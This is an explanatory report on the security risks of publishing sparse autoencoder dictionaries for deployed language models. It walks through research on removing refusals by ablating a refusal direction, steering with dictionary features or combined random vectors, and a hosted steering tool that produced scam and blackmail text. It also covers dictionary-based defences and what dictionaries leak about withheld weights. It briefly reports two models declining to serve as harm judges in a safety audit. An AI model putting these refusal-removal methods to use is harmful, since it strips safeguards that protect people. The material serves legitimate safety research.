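# Security and misuse risks of publishing sparse dictionaries for deployed language models

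## What a published dictionary contains and who could use it

A sparse dictionary describes what happens inside a language model as it processes text. The model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. A dictionary translates these numbers into a large set of features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable concept, such as Polish surnames or Chinese text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use dictionaries to trace a model's behaviour to its internal causes. Since 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba's Qwen team have published dictionaries, or displays of them, for their own models.

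Publishing these dictionaries raises security concerns because some of the models already have many users. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and someone might use a dictionary to switch off those refusals. Someone might also use it to reconstruct the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which many developers keep secret. The dictionary, or the web pages that display it, might expose private text or text from the training data.

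Whether someone can do any of this depends heavily on what they have besides the dictionary. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on their own machine, but outsiders can use a closed-weight model only through the developer's service. Even where a harm is possible, the relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do without it.

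### From text to activations

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block carries information from one token's position to another's. The feed-forward block, which researchers also call the MLP, processes each position by itself. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, set out, each block computes something from the vector and adds the result back in:

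x_mid = x + attention(x, earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The vector at each position is therefore a running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no computing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model turns the final total into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to pick the next token.

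An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one piece of text. The worked example below uses Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 48 layers and a residual stream that holds 2,048 numbers per token at each layer. A ten-token sentence therefore produces close to a million numbers in the residual stream alone.

Reading the stream's coordinates one at a time reveals little. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole coordinate system, along with the matrices that read from or write to the stream, without changing the model's behavior, so a single coordinate need not mean anything. Directions, which are particular mixtures of all 2,048 coordinates, are better candidates for meaning, and a dictionary is essentially a long list of directions.

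### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The usual way to find such directions is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network with an encoder and a decoder, which researchers train on a very large number of activations from one place in the model. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for Google's dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, it consists of two equations:

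f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is an activation. The matrix W_enc has one row per feature, and multiplying it by x scores how well x matches each row. The vector b_enc shifts the scores, and the function σ sets the weak ones to zero. The result, f(x), is a list of feature strengths that is far longer than x and mostly zeros.

Each feature has a decoder direction, which is one column of W_dec. The decoder then multiplies each direction by the strength of its feature and adds the results and b_dec to get x̂, an approximation of the original activation x. Training adjusts all four sets of numbers so that x̂ is close to x while few features are active.

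Without a limit on active features, a network with many more features than there are numbers in x could copy its input in countless uninformative ways. If it can use only a few features at a time, it copies the input best when each feature represents a pattern that recurs in the data. Early SAEs kept the number of active features low with a penalty on their total strength. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) objected that this penalty also shrinks every strength towards zero. They instead used TopK, which keeps the k largest scores and discards the others. Google's dictionaries use JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold and zeroes any score below it.

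This procedure isn't defined in terms of concepts, but in practice many features match one, though not all do. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page gives a clear example, a feature for words related to cats that becomes active on the phrase "I like cats". However, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reports that many of the 16 million features in its GPT-4 dictionary remained hard to interpret, including some with no clear pattern.

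A dictionary also loses information, so reviewers and attackers who rely on one get an incomplete view of the model. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with a dictionary's reconstructions, its predictions dropped to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

A transcoder has the same two-part structure as an SAE and, according to Dunefsky and colleagues, differs only in its training objective. An SAE is trained to reproduce its own input, while a transcoder is trained to take the input to a feed-forward block and approximate the block's output, MLP(x). The SAE therefore describes a state of the model, and the transcoder describes a step in its computation. Their features look about equally readable. When Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind from one small model, without knowing which was which, they could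 interpret 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's.

The difference matters more for secrecy, because a transcoder imitates part of the model itself. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found in each a distinct group of features that closely match individual neurons of the original block.

### One release in numbers

Qwen-Scope is a set of SAEs for seven Qwen models, which Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, describe. One of the seven is Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. For this model Qwen published a dictionary with 131,072 features per layer, 64 times the width of the residual stream, in 48 files, one for each layer. Every file contains the same four arrays of numbers (tensors, in the usual jargon):

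| Tensor | Shape | Numbers it holds |
|---|---|---|
| W_enc | 131,072 × 2,048 | 268,435,456 |
| W_dec | 2,048 × 131,072 | 268,435,456 |
| b_enc | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| b_dec | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| One layer | | about 537 million |
| All 48 layers | | about 25.8 billion |

The model has 30.5 billion parameters, according to Qwen, so the dictionary is about 85 per cent as large as the model. It is not a copy of the model and cannot produce text. It takes activations as input, and only the running model can supply those. A user does not need the whole dictionary, because each layer's file works without the others. At four bytes a number, one layer would take up about 2.1 gigabytes.

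For each token, the encoder computes 131,072 scores and keeps the 100 highest, fewer than one in a thousand. The decoder rebuilds the activation's 2,048 numbers from those 100 scores.

Deng and colleagues trained this dictionary on the base version of the model, which differs from the version people talk to because it has not had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some of them. Six of the seven Qwen-Scope models are also base versions. Qwen states in its model card that applying a base dictionary to the later versions is reasonable in most situations, but gives no measurement to support this. McDougall and colleagues addressed the same gap by training their base dictionaries further on chats. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs directly on the instruction-tuned Qwen3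 models, using a public collection of web text called FineWeb-Edu and none of Qwen's in-house data. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it therefore no longer controls whether a dictionary for that model exists.

### The parts of a release

A developer can publish some pieces of a dictionary and hold back others. The pieces differ in what they let an outsider do:

- The encoder turns activations into feature strengths. It is useful to someone who can read the model's activations, since without them it has no input.
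- The decoder contains the decoder directions, which are what a person needs in order to steer with the dictionary.
- Labels are short descriptions of what each feature seems to respond to.
- Example texts are passages in which a feature was strongly active. They are real text from some corpus, so this is the piece most likely to contain a name or an address.
- Lists of affected output words show which tokens a feature makes more or less likely. The publisher computes them from the decoder direction and the model's own output matrix.
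- A hosted tool lets visitors search the features in a browser and, if the host allows it, run the model on their own text or steer it.

A feature page shows the label, example texts and word lists for one feature. Developers do publish the parts of a release separately. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, put the weights of Google's first set of dictionaries on the file-sharing site Hugging Face and an interactive demonstration on Neuronpedia, a separate website that hosts feature pages. Neuronpedia (2026) hosted the pages for a Qwen-Scope dictionary of Qwen3.5-27B without offering to run the model. OpenAI went furthest, sharing a viewer for GPT-4's features but releasing downloadable autoencoders only for GPT-2 small, a much older open model.

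Outsiders can sometimes recreate a piece that a publisher withholds. Qwen's files for Qwen3-30B-A3B contain the four tensors and no labels, but anyone with the encoder and the open model can make labels. Deng and colleagues describe the standard method, which is to collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and have a capable language model summarise what they share. They also describe a method that needs no labels, which is to run texts with and without some property through the encoder and look for the features whose average strength differs most between the two sets. Leaving out the labels for an open-weight model therefore does little more than add to the time and computing an outsider needs.

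Small omissions from a release's documentation can make a dictionary harder to use. A dictionary needs activations in the same form as its training data, and that form varies between releases. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries need several steps of normalisation first, and that the Qwen team filtered out unusually large activations without stating the exact threshold. The missing threshold looks like an oversight, and it hampers honest reviewers as much as anybody else.

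### Steering

To steer a model is to change its behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. The basic operation is one addition:

x′ = x + αv

The vector v is a direction in the model's activation space, such as a feature's decoder direction, and α sets the strength. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative α suppresses it. The later layers then process x′ instead of x. Because the residual stream carries the change forward, one change in the middle of the model can affect everything after it without altering the weights.

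Deng and colleagues give harmless examples. A Qwen3 model that was asked a question in English drifted into Chinese partway through its answer. They found that a feature for Chinese text was strongly active, and when they suppressed it, the answer stayed in English. In another experiment, they amplified a feature connected with repetition and made a normally behaved model repeat itself. They had first tried to use steering to produce better answers for training, but gave up because tasks with several exact steps of reasoning needed more than a push in one direction. They concluded that "undesirable behaviors are easier to induce than correct ones". This gives some reason to worry about misuse, although they were writing about repetition and did not test refusals in that experiment.

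Using the formula requires replacing x with x′ inside the running model, so a decoder direction can steer only a model whose activations the user can modify. In the Qwen example, the direction is a list of 2,048 numbers. Pasting those numbers into a chat window only sends them to the model as text, which does not replace x with x′.

The direction is also specific to one layer of one model. Elhage and colleagues describe how a model's internal coordinates can be rotated without changing its behavior, so two models could behave identically and still represent the same concept with entirely different lists of numbers. Any claim that a direction from one model works in another therefore needs experimental evidence.

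Researchers can also compute v, a steering vector, without a dictionary by comparing a model's activations on two contrasting sets of texts. McDougall and colleagues describe comprehensive suites of SAEs as costly relative to this technique.

### Four kinds of access

The table shows whether each of the three feared harms is possible at four levels of access. The outsider has the complete dictionary, including both matrices, in the first three rows and only the feature pages in the last. "Possible" means possible in principle; experiments would have to measure how often an attempt succeeds.

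| Access | Removing refusals by steering | Learning withheld weights | Exposing private or training text | What else an attacker would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Possible | Does not arise: the weights are public | Possible | A machine that can run the model; a way to find the relevant features |
| Closed weights, with an interface for steering or for reading activations | Possible if the interface accepts changes to activations and the developer does not block the relevant ones | Possible, from the tensors and from any activations the interface returns | Possible | An account; permissions wide enough for the attack; a way past the developer's monitoring |
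| Closed weights, text interface only | Not possible | Possible, from the tensors alone | Possible, mainly from example texts | For weights, a mathematical route from the tensors to the model; for text, a way to confirm where it came from |
| Feature pages alone | Not possible | At most a faint trace, through the lists of affected output words | Possible, from example texts and labels | A page that displays sensitive text, and a way to confirm where it came from |

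If a model's weights are open, an attacker has everything needed to steer it. Little software work is required, because Decode Research's *qwen3-30b-a3b-base* listing provides the Qwen dictionary layer by layer, ready to load. Qwen's terms of use prohibit harmful interference with the model, but a downloaded file works the same for people who ignore them. It is unclear how much the published dictionary adds to the risk, since the same attacker could compute a steering vector without any dictionary, train a private dictionary, or retrain the model until it stops refusing. The published dictionary might add convenience, or perhaps allow a more precise intervention that does less damage to the model's other abilities.

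The developer of a closed model controls, through its interface, how users can apply a published dictionary to the model. If the interface accepts any vector a user sends, the published decoder gives users a large stock of vectors to try. If it instead offers a menu of named features with a slider for each, users can steer the model without the decoder, so publishing the decoder adds nothing to that ability. The danger then comes from the features on the menu, which the developer can remove. If the interface only returns activations and accepts no changes to them, users can run the encoder on those activations but cannot steer the model.

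If outsiders can only exchange text with a closed model, the encoder has no activations to read and the decoder has nowhere to write. An attacker might still study the features for hints about how to word a prompt, but with text access alone they would be guessing. McDougall and colleagues list help with finding new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) among the research uses they hope for, but they have open models in mind, where a researcher can watch the features respond to each attempt. The threat to the weights does not depend on access to the running model, because the dictionary's tensors are in the withheld model's own coordinates and a person can analyse them offline for as long as they like.

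A publisher can also withhold the tensors and release only feature pages, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. The privacy question remains, because readers can see the example texts without access to any model. How serious it is depends on where the examples come from, which the publisher can choose. A developer that trained its dictionary on in-house data, as the Qwen team did, could still take the examples on its feature pages from a public corpus.

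## Experiments on removing refusal with dictionary features

For an open-weight model, the added risk of publishing a dictionary depends on whether it makes refusals easier to remove or lets an attacker remove them with less damage to the model. Experiments so far suggest that a dictionary helps an attacker little, although the dictionary experiments used small models. Vectors computed without a dictionary usually removed more refusals than dictionary features did. Features sampled without regard to refusal removed about as many refusals as random vectors did.

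### Steering without a dictionary

A single direction largely governs refusal in many chat models, as Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found. To compute it, they took a model's average activation on harmful requests and subtracted its average on harmless ones:

r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

They then removed this direction from the model's activations as it ran. Ordinary steering adds the same vector whatever the activation happens to be. Their method, directional ablation, instead measures how much of each activation lies along r and takes out exactly that amount:

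x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to a length of one, and x · r̂ is the amount of x that lies along r̂. The rest of the activation does not change.

Arditi and colleagues tested the method on JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories. The unmodified chat models refused nearly all of them. After the researchers ablated the direction, the models mostly stopped refusing and gave unsafe answers. Adding r instead made the models refuse harmless instructions. Both interventions required only two sets of example requests and access to the model's activations, not a dictionary.

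Later research suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two replies to the single-direction account from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising that a request is harmful from a direction for refusing it, so a model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has led it to answer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals of requests that were too vague. The directions differed, but steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A sparse autoencoder helped explain why by showing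 that the kinds of refusal shared a core of features, while other features shaped the style of each kind. An attacker does not need this explanation to remove refusal, because one working direction is enough.

Dictionary-free steering works much better on some models than on others. *Breaking Bad* (Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) audited eight open-weight models with two methods that each derive a direction from contrasting prompts. Universal Steering learns the direction from labelled examples and applies it at every layer. Representation Engineering takes the main axis of difference between paired prompts and applies it at selected layers. The researchers set the steering strength for each model with an automated search over ten requests, then tested the models on 100 new requests. The table shows the compliance rates.

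| Model | Universal Steering | Representation Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (compressed to 4 bits) | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 0% |

Neither method worked on GPT-oss-120B, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models in the audit. The search found no usable steering strength, because the model mostly refused under weaker steering and produced gibberish under stronger steering. Its zeros apply only to these two methods, and a different one might still succeed. For most of the other models, at least one dictionary-free method removed more than half of the refusals, so a dictionary would have to beat that level.

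### Steering with ordinary features

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025; substantially revised February 2026) reports the largest test of dictionary features. The researchers sampled 1,000 features from a dictionary that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had trained for Llama 3.1 8B. They steered the model with these features one at a time, testing each on all 100 JailbreakBench requests. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each answer was harmful and counted incoherent answers as safe.

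The compliance rate was 0% without steering and averaged 4.6% with feature steering in the revised version. Steering with random directions, which correspond to no concept, also produced an average of 4.6%.

The equal averages do not show whether features are more dangerous than noise, because the researchers applied the features and the random directions at different layers, and the effect depends strongly on the layer. The middle layers were the most vulnerable and the late layers much less so. In a separate comparison, they matched the layer and the strength but used only one harmful request. Compliance rates were 1 to 4 percentage points higher with the features than with the random directions. This is weak evidence that features do slightly more damage than noise, because the difference is small and comes from a single request.

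According to the revised paper, 817 of the 1,000 sampled features broke at least one refusal, and the most effective broke 35 of the 100. The number that broke five or more is 353 in the text but 668 in a figure caption. The text of the first version, from September 2025, also has 668, along with a much higher average compliance rate of 11%, so the caption is probably out of date and 353 the current figure. In an appendix, Korznikov and colleagues report that 387 of 1,000 random directions broke five or more refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, slightly more than the 353 features, though again under different settings.

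Other figures changed between the versions. The first version of *The Rogue Scalpel* reported that random steering raised compliance to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the request, and described feature steering as "even more harmful". The revision lowered the range to between 1% and 13%, and its abstract in the conference listing now describes the harmful potential of features as comparable to that of random vectors. People who cite the paper as evidence that dictionaries are especially dangerous are relying on a claim that the revision softened.

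Steering vectors made without a dictionary can also weaken refusals by accident. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited vectors from Contrastive Activation Addition, a widely used method that compares activations on contrasting examples of a behaviour. Steering raised the success rate of jailbreak prompts by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%, depending on the target behaviour. A developer who lets customers adjust a model's style through its activations therefore runs some risk of weakening its refusals, whether or not the vectors come from a dictionary.

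Because so many vectors have some effect, a steering experiment needs a random control to show that its result comes from the chosen direction. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) steered five released models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 60 harmful requests and compared a targeted direction with a single random one. Only Qwen2.5-7B showed a clear difference, complying with 16 requests under targeted steering and 8 under random steering. This suggests that about half of the apparent success on Qwen2.5-7B came from disturbing the model, regardless of direction. The steering was weak, so the result does not contradict the high rates that Agarwal and colleagues obtained after searching for the best strength.

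Random steering also matters for closed services that accept arbitrary vectors. Korznikov and colleagues combined random directions into a single vector that raised compliance on unseen requests to about four times the rate for ordinary random steering, averaged across models. On Falcon3-7B the rate rose from 5.7% to 63.4%, but on Qwen2.5-32B the combined vector did worse than ordinary random steering. The method requires only the ability to steer the model and read its answers, with no dictionary, weights or harmful training data. If a developer offers that ability without other safeguards, withholding the dictionary will not protect the model's refusals.

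### Features chosen for their role in refusal

Korznikov and colleagues sampled features at random, whereas a competent attacker would look for the features that sustain refusal. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched for such features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using public dictionaries for both. They computed a refusal direction with Arditi and colleagues' method and collected the features from each dictionary whose decoder directions were closest to it. For each harmful request, they narrowed this set to the features that mattered, suppressed them, and checked whether the model answered.

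With the selected features suppressed, Llama complied with 70% of 861 harmful requests and Gemma with 33%. The paper's figures without suppression are 71 for Llama and 4 for Gemma, which appear to be numbers of requests, or about 8% and 0.5%. Across all the requests, the search selected 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Suppressing an equal number of randomly chosen active features broke no refusals in Llama and only five in Gemma, so the selected features sustained the refusals and the results did not come from disturbing the models in general.

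The search also found backup features. Of the features that the pruning had marked as critical, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma were inactive on the requests in question. When Prakash and colleagues left these out of the set they suppressed, the number of requests that Llama answered fell from roughly 600 to 372, and the number for Gemma fell from roughly 280 to 103. Suppressing a feature that stays at zero should change nothing, so suppressing the active features had evidently activated the dormant ones, which then restored the refusal. Researchers call this the hydra effect. Someone who suppresses only the features they can see firing may therefore find that the model still refuses.

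This is a roundabout route for an attacker, because the search begins with a direction that can already remove refusals by itself and takes thousands of additional model runs to turn that direction into a list of features. Prakash and colleagues also tried choosing features without starting from the refusal direction. They adapted a method from *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, in which O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for features that were active while a model was refusing. Suppressing the features chosen this way gave a success rate of at most 10% on Gemma and 7% on Llama.

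Prakash and colleagues found that suppressing the selected features worsened the model's next-word predictions slightly more than ablating the single refusal direction did. They attribute this to the features representing many things besides refusal.

An informal comparison on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters likewise found dictionary-free steering nearly twice as effective as dictionary steering at overriding refusals. A hybrid of the two beat both, though it slightly reduced performance on harmless requests. The hybrid result is the clearest hint that a dictionary could make an attack more effective, but it comes from one very small model with little tuning of any of the methods, so it needs a proper test before it can support a conclusion.

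### Filtering features by label

A publisher worried about misuse might remove the dangerous features before releasing a dictionary, as Goodfire did with some of its own features. This only works if the publisher can tell which features are dangerous, and the obvious way to do that is to read their labels.

Feature labels are a poor guide to which features affect refusal. The most effective features in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment represented harmless concepts, including "brand identity", which a company might reasonably use to control the tone of its marketing copy. Prakash and colleagues selected features for their role in refusal, but most of the labels concerned programming constructs and punctuation, and only some concerned harm or violence. They also asked three annotators to judge from a feature's label and example texts which kinds of harmful request it related to. The annotators'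 majority answer matched the kinds of request that activated the feature only 13.42% of the time.

Labels fail here partly because they summarise the texts that activate a feature, whereas steering adds the feature's direction to texts where the feature would normally be weak or absent, often at an unnatural strength. O'Brien and colleagues note that a description can be accurate about when a feature is active without predicting the effect of amplifying it.

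A publisher could instead try to filter features by geometry, removing those whose decoder directions resemble the refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues checked the 30 features that had broken the most refusals. Their average cosine similarity to the refusal direction was 0.027, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two unrelated directions in a space the size of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so this filter would have caught almost none of the 30 features.

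Li and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the effects of their own vectors to overlap with the part of activation space that handles refusal. The two findings may be compatible. If refusal depends on a family of directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues argue, a vector could miss the best-known direction and still interfere with the others. However, nobody has yet shown that this explains the effects of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment.

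Testing each feature directly is more reliable but hardly practical. A feature that made the model comply with one harmful request was often little more likely than average to work on another, even within the same category of harm, so a publisher would have to test every feature against a long and growing list of requests. Removing every feature that worked on at least one of the 100 requests would mean discarding 817 of the 1,000 features that Korznikov and colleagues tried. For an open-weight model, even that would achieve little, since users can steer with other directions.

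Filtering makes more sense for a hosted service, where users can choose only from the features on offer. Korznikov and colleagues tested such a service, Goodfire's public interface, which let customers steer Llama 3.1 8B with named features. They selected the "brand identity" feature and used Goodfire's default steering settings. The steered model complied with harmful requests, including ones for a scam email and a blackmail message. It sometimes gave a disclaimer before supplying the content, and sometimes presented the content as fiction.

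The Goodfire test is a demonstration and gives no failure rate. Korznikov and colleagues chose a feature that they already knew to be effective and published answers to five requests. The test also added little danger, since anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B, but the same design would add more for a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that misuse of feature steering requires direct access to a model's weights and so adds nothing to the threat from fine-tuning, which is further training that can remove a model's safeguards. The Goodfire test is an exception, because the researchers steered the model without using direct access to its weights.

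Besides filtering, a host could cap steering strength or screen the model's answers with a separate classifier. Neither measure requires knowing which features are dangerous. The Goodfire test succeeded at default strength, so any cap would have to be lower than the defaults at the time.

### Using features to strengthen refusals

People can use the same dictionaries to make models refuse more reliably. A publisher has to judge whether this benefit offsets the small increase in misuse.

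Early results were discouraging. O'Brien and colleagues trained a dictionary for Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and steered the model by amplifying one feature that was active when it refused. The table compares two strengths of steering with the unmodified model and with a simple alternative, a system prompt (a standing instruction) to consider safety before answering. WildGuard is a set of harmful and harmless prompts. Crescendo is an attack that works up to a harmful request over several turns of conversation. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

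| Measure | Unmodified | Milder steering | Stronger steering | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Harmless prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

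Steering made the model refuse far more harmful prompts, but it also made the model refuse many harmless ones and get ordinary questions wrong. Refusals did not account for the wrong answers, since the researchers found no case in which the steered model refused a question from the ability tests. The system prompt stopped more Crescendo attacks than either strength of steering and had almost no effect on accuracy.

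O'Brien and colleagues found that amplifying a feature for Western philosophy could reduce accuracy even more than amplifying the refusal feature, so the damage was not specific to refusal. With the philosophy feature amplified, the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. A smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off. If strong feature steering makes a model worse at mathematics and factual recall, an attacker who uses it to make the model comply may get unreliable answers.

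Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, obtained much better results by choosing features differently. Their method, CC-Delta, compares a harmful request on its own with the same request inside a jailbreak prompt, using only the words the two versions share. It uses statistical tests to find the features that the jailbreak consistently changes, then shifts those features back towards their values for the plain request.

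They tested this on four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, using public dictionaries not designed for the purpose. The tests covered thirteen kinds of jailbreak, and the method had learned from only five of them. On all four models, it balanced safety and usefulness better than Contrastive Activation Addition, the dictionary-free method that Li and colleagues audited. It preserved general knowledge, instruction following and fluency better in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other. It was also more resistant to PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt in response to the target's answers.

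CC-Delta still reduced the models' performance, mainly in how well they followed ordinary instructions. On three of the four models, a defence that retrains the model made it safer than CC-Delta did, but the user could not adjust the resulting loss of performance.

Two further results suggest that the dictionary contributed to the improvement. When the researchers removed the careful selection of features, the model's usefulness collapsed. When they applied the same comparison of shared words directly to activations, without a dictionary, stronger steering no longer made the model safer. Assogba and colleagues also found that a good defence often needs tens or hundreds of features, which may explain why O'Brien and colleagues got poor results with a single feature.

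CC-Delta is the best evidence that a dictionary can make steering more precise, and this advantage might extend to attacks. Assogba and colleagues acknowledge that others could repurpose the technique to elicit undesirable behaviour. They also show that, for any fixed choice of features and strength, the intervention reduces to adding a single vector to the activations. Someone could therefore use a dictionary to compute the vector and then share it without the dictionary. Assogba and colleagues tested only the defence, so it is unknown whether the method would also remove refusals with less damage than Arditi and colleagues' direction does.

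Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, built a set of 900 harder prompts, in which a plausible task conceals the harmful request, and found that existing feature-steering methods handled them badly. Some methods barely changed the model's answers. Others seemed to make the model safer but had broken it, so that it produced neither harmful content nor a coherent refusal. REINS suppresses the features that support the harmful answer and, in the same run, amplifies features associated with refusing. An optional gate skips this steering when a prompt looks safe.

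Ding and colleagues report that REINS greatly reduced harmful answers and largely preserved general ability. However, they tested it on two small Qwen3.5 base models, which lack refusal training, so the results may not hold for the chat models people use. They had revised the prompts until one of the two models reliably answered them, which makes harmful answers before steering look more common than they would on an independent set. REINS also needs a lot of computation, because the model must begin an unsteered answer before the method can identify which features support that answer.

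Publishers of dictionaries treat refusal steering as a normal use of their work. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* used it as the main demonstration of what its Qwen3 features could do. It cautioned that the method might not work for behaviours other than refusal.

### Small models and automated judges

All five teams that steered individual features and reported results in detail (Korznikov, Prakash, O'Brien, Assogba, Ding and their colleagues) worked with models of 9 billion parameters or fewer. These models contain less knowledge than the largest deployed ones, so an answer that counts as compliance may contain little that would help anyone cause harm. There is also no clear trend with size to extrapolate to larger models. In Agarwal and colleagues' audit, the larger Llama model was easier to steer than the smaller one, but steering failed completely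 on the larger GPT-oss model and succeeded on 94% of requests with the smaller one. For the Phi models, the effect of size depended on the method.

Deployed services may also have safeguards that these experiments left out. Developers can run separate classifiers on prompts and answers, and steering the main model does not disable them. These classifiers are imperfect, though. Assogba and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation service did not fully stop the PAIR attack.

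The compliance rates depend on automated judges, which differ in what they count. A judge that searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" can mistake gibberish for compliance because it contains no apology, while one that looks for harmful content will classify it as safe. The second kind of judge can therefore make a defence look effective when it has only broken the model. Korznikov and colleagues checked 100 answers that their judge had called harmful and found that 94 were. They did not check how many harmful answers the judge had missed, so they treat their rates as a lower bound. Agarwal and colleagues used xAI's Grok-4 both to write the harmful requests and to judge the answers. They also tried to use GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges, but both models declined.

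Even an accurate judge of this kind assesses only whether an answer looks harmful and responds to the request, not whether the instructions would work. O'Brien and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that a heavily steered model would get them right. A more informative experiment would remove refusals from one large model separately by ablating a direction, by fine-tuning and with a dictionary, and have experts check how many answers were correct under each method. None of the studies above made that comparison.

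## What a dictionary reveals about withheld weights, derived from its mathematics

An outsider with only text access to a closed model could use a complete dictionary to find the model's exact main dimensions and learn roughly how it arranges concepts. A transcoder would also approximate the model's feed-forward blocks. Neither kind of dictionary describes how attention determines which tokens the model draws on. There appears to be no published attack that recovers a model's weights from a dictionary.

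Suppose Qwen had kept the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B secret and published only the dictionary. The table lists what an outsider could learn from each part of the release, and from some parts that the release does not include. "Proved" means the result follows from algebra, "measured" means researchers have checked it on open models, and "plausible" means it is a reasonable but untested inference.

| Part of a release | What an outsider could learn | Basis |
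|---|---|---|
| Tensor shapes | The width of the residual stream | Proved |
| One file for every layer | The number of layers | Proved |
| b_dec | The average activation, minus an unknown correction | Proved for a fully trained SAE |
| W_dec | Which features lie close together, and where the representation changes between layers | Measured |
| Early-layer features | Rough versions of some token embeddings | Measured |
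| A transcoder | An approximation of the feed-forward block, with imperfect copies of many neurons | Measured |
| A complete table of effects on output words | The output matrix, up to one unknown transformation | Proved |
| The same table together with W_dec | The output matrix itself | Proved |
| Lists of the top ten words | Some groups of words that the model treats as similar | Measured |
| Top-ten lists with scores, together with W_dec | The output matrix's entries for a few frequent tokens | Plausible |

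### Dimensions and the decoder bias

The decoder matrix has 2,048 rows, so the model's residual stream must hold 2,048 numbers per token, which is its hidden size. The 48 files show that the model has 48 layers. The 131,072 columns reveal nothing about the model, because the people who trained the dictionary chose that number.

A partial release can also reveal how many layers a model has. McDougall and colleagues trained some dictionaries on four layers of each model and gave their positions as 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of the way through. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the 50 per cent position is layer 31, which implies about 62 layers in total, and the model does have 62.

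These dimensions are a poor guide to a model's overall size. Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3.5 35B-A3B all have a hidden size of 2,048, but Qwen3.5 35B-A3B has about 20 times as many parameters as Qwen3 1.7B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many small feed-forward blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. The shape of a residual-stream dictionary does not show how many blocks there are. The hidden size can also be recovered without a dictionary, as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) did for five OpenAI models.

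The decoder bias, b_dec, is what an SAE outputs when no feature is active. Training minimises the average squared error, and for given feature strengths the bias with the lowest error is:

b_dec = mean(x) − W_dec mean(f)

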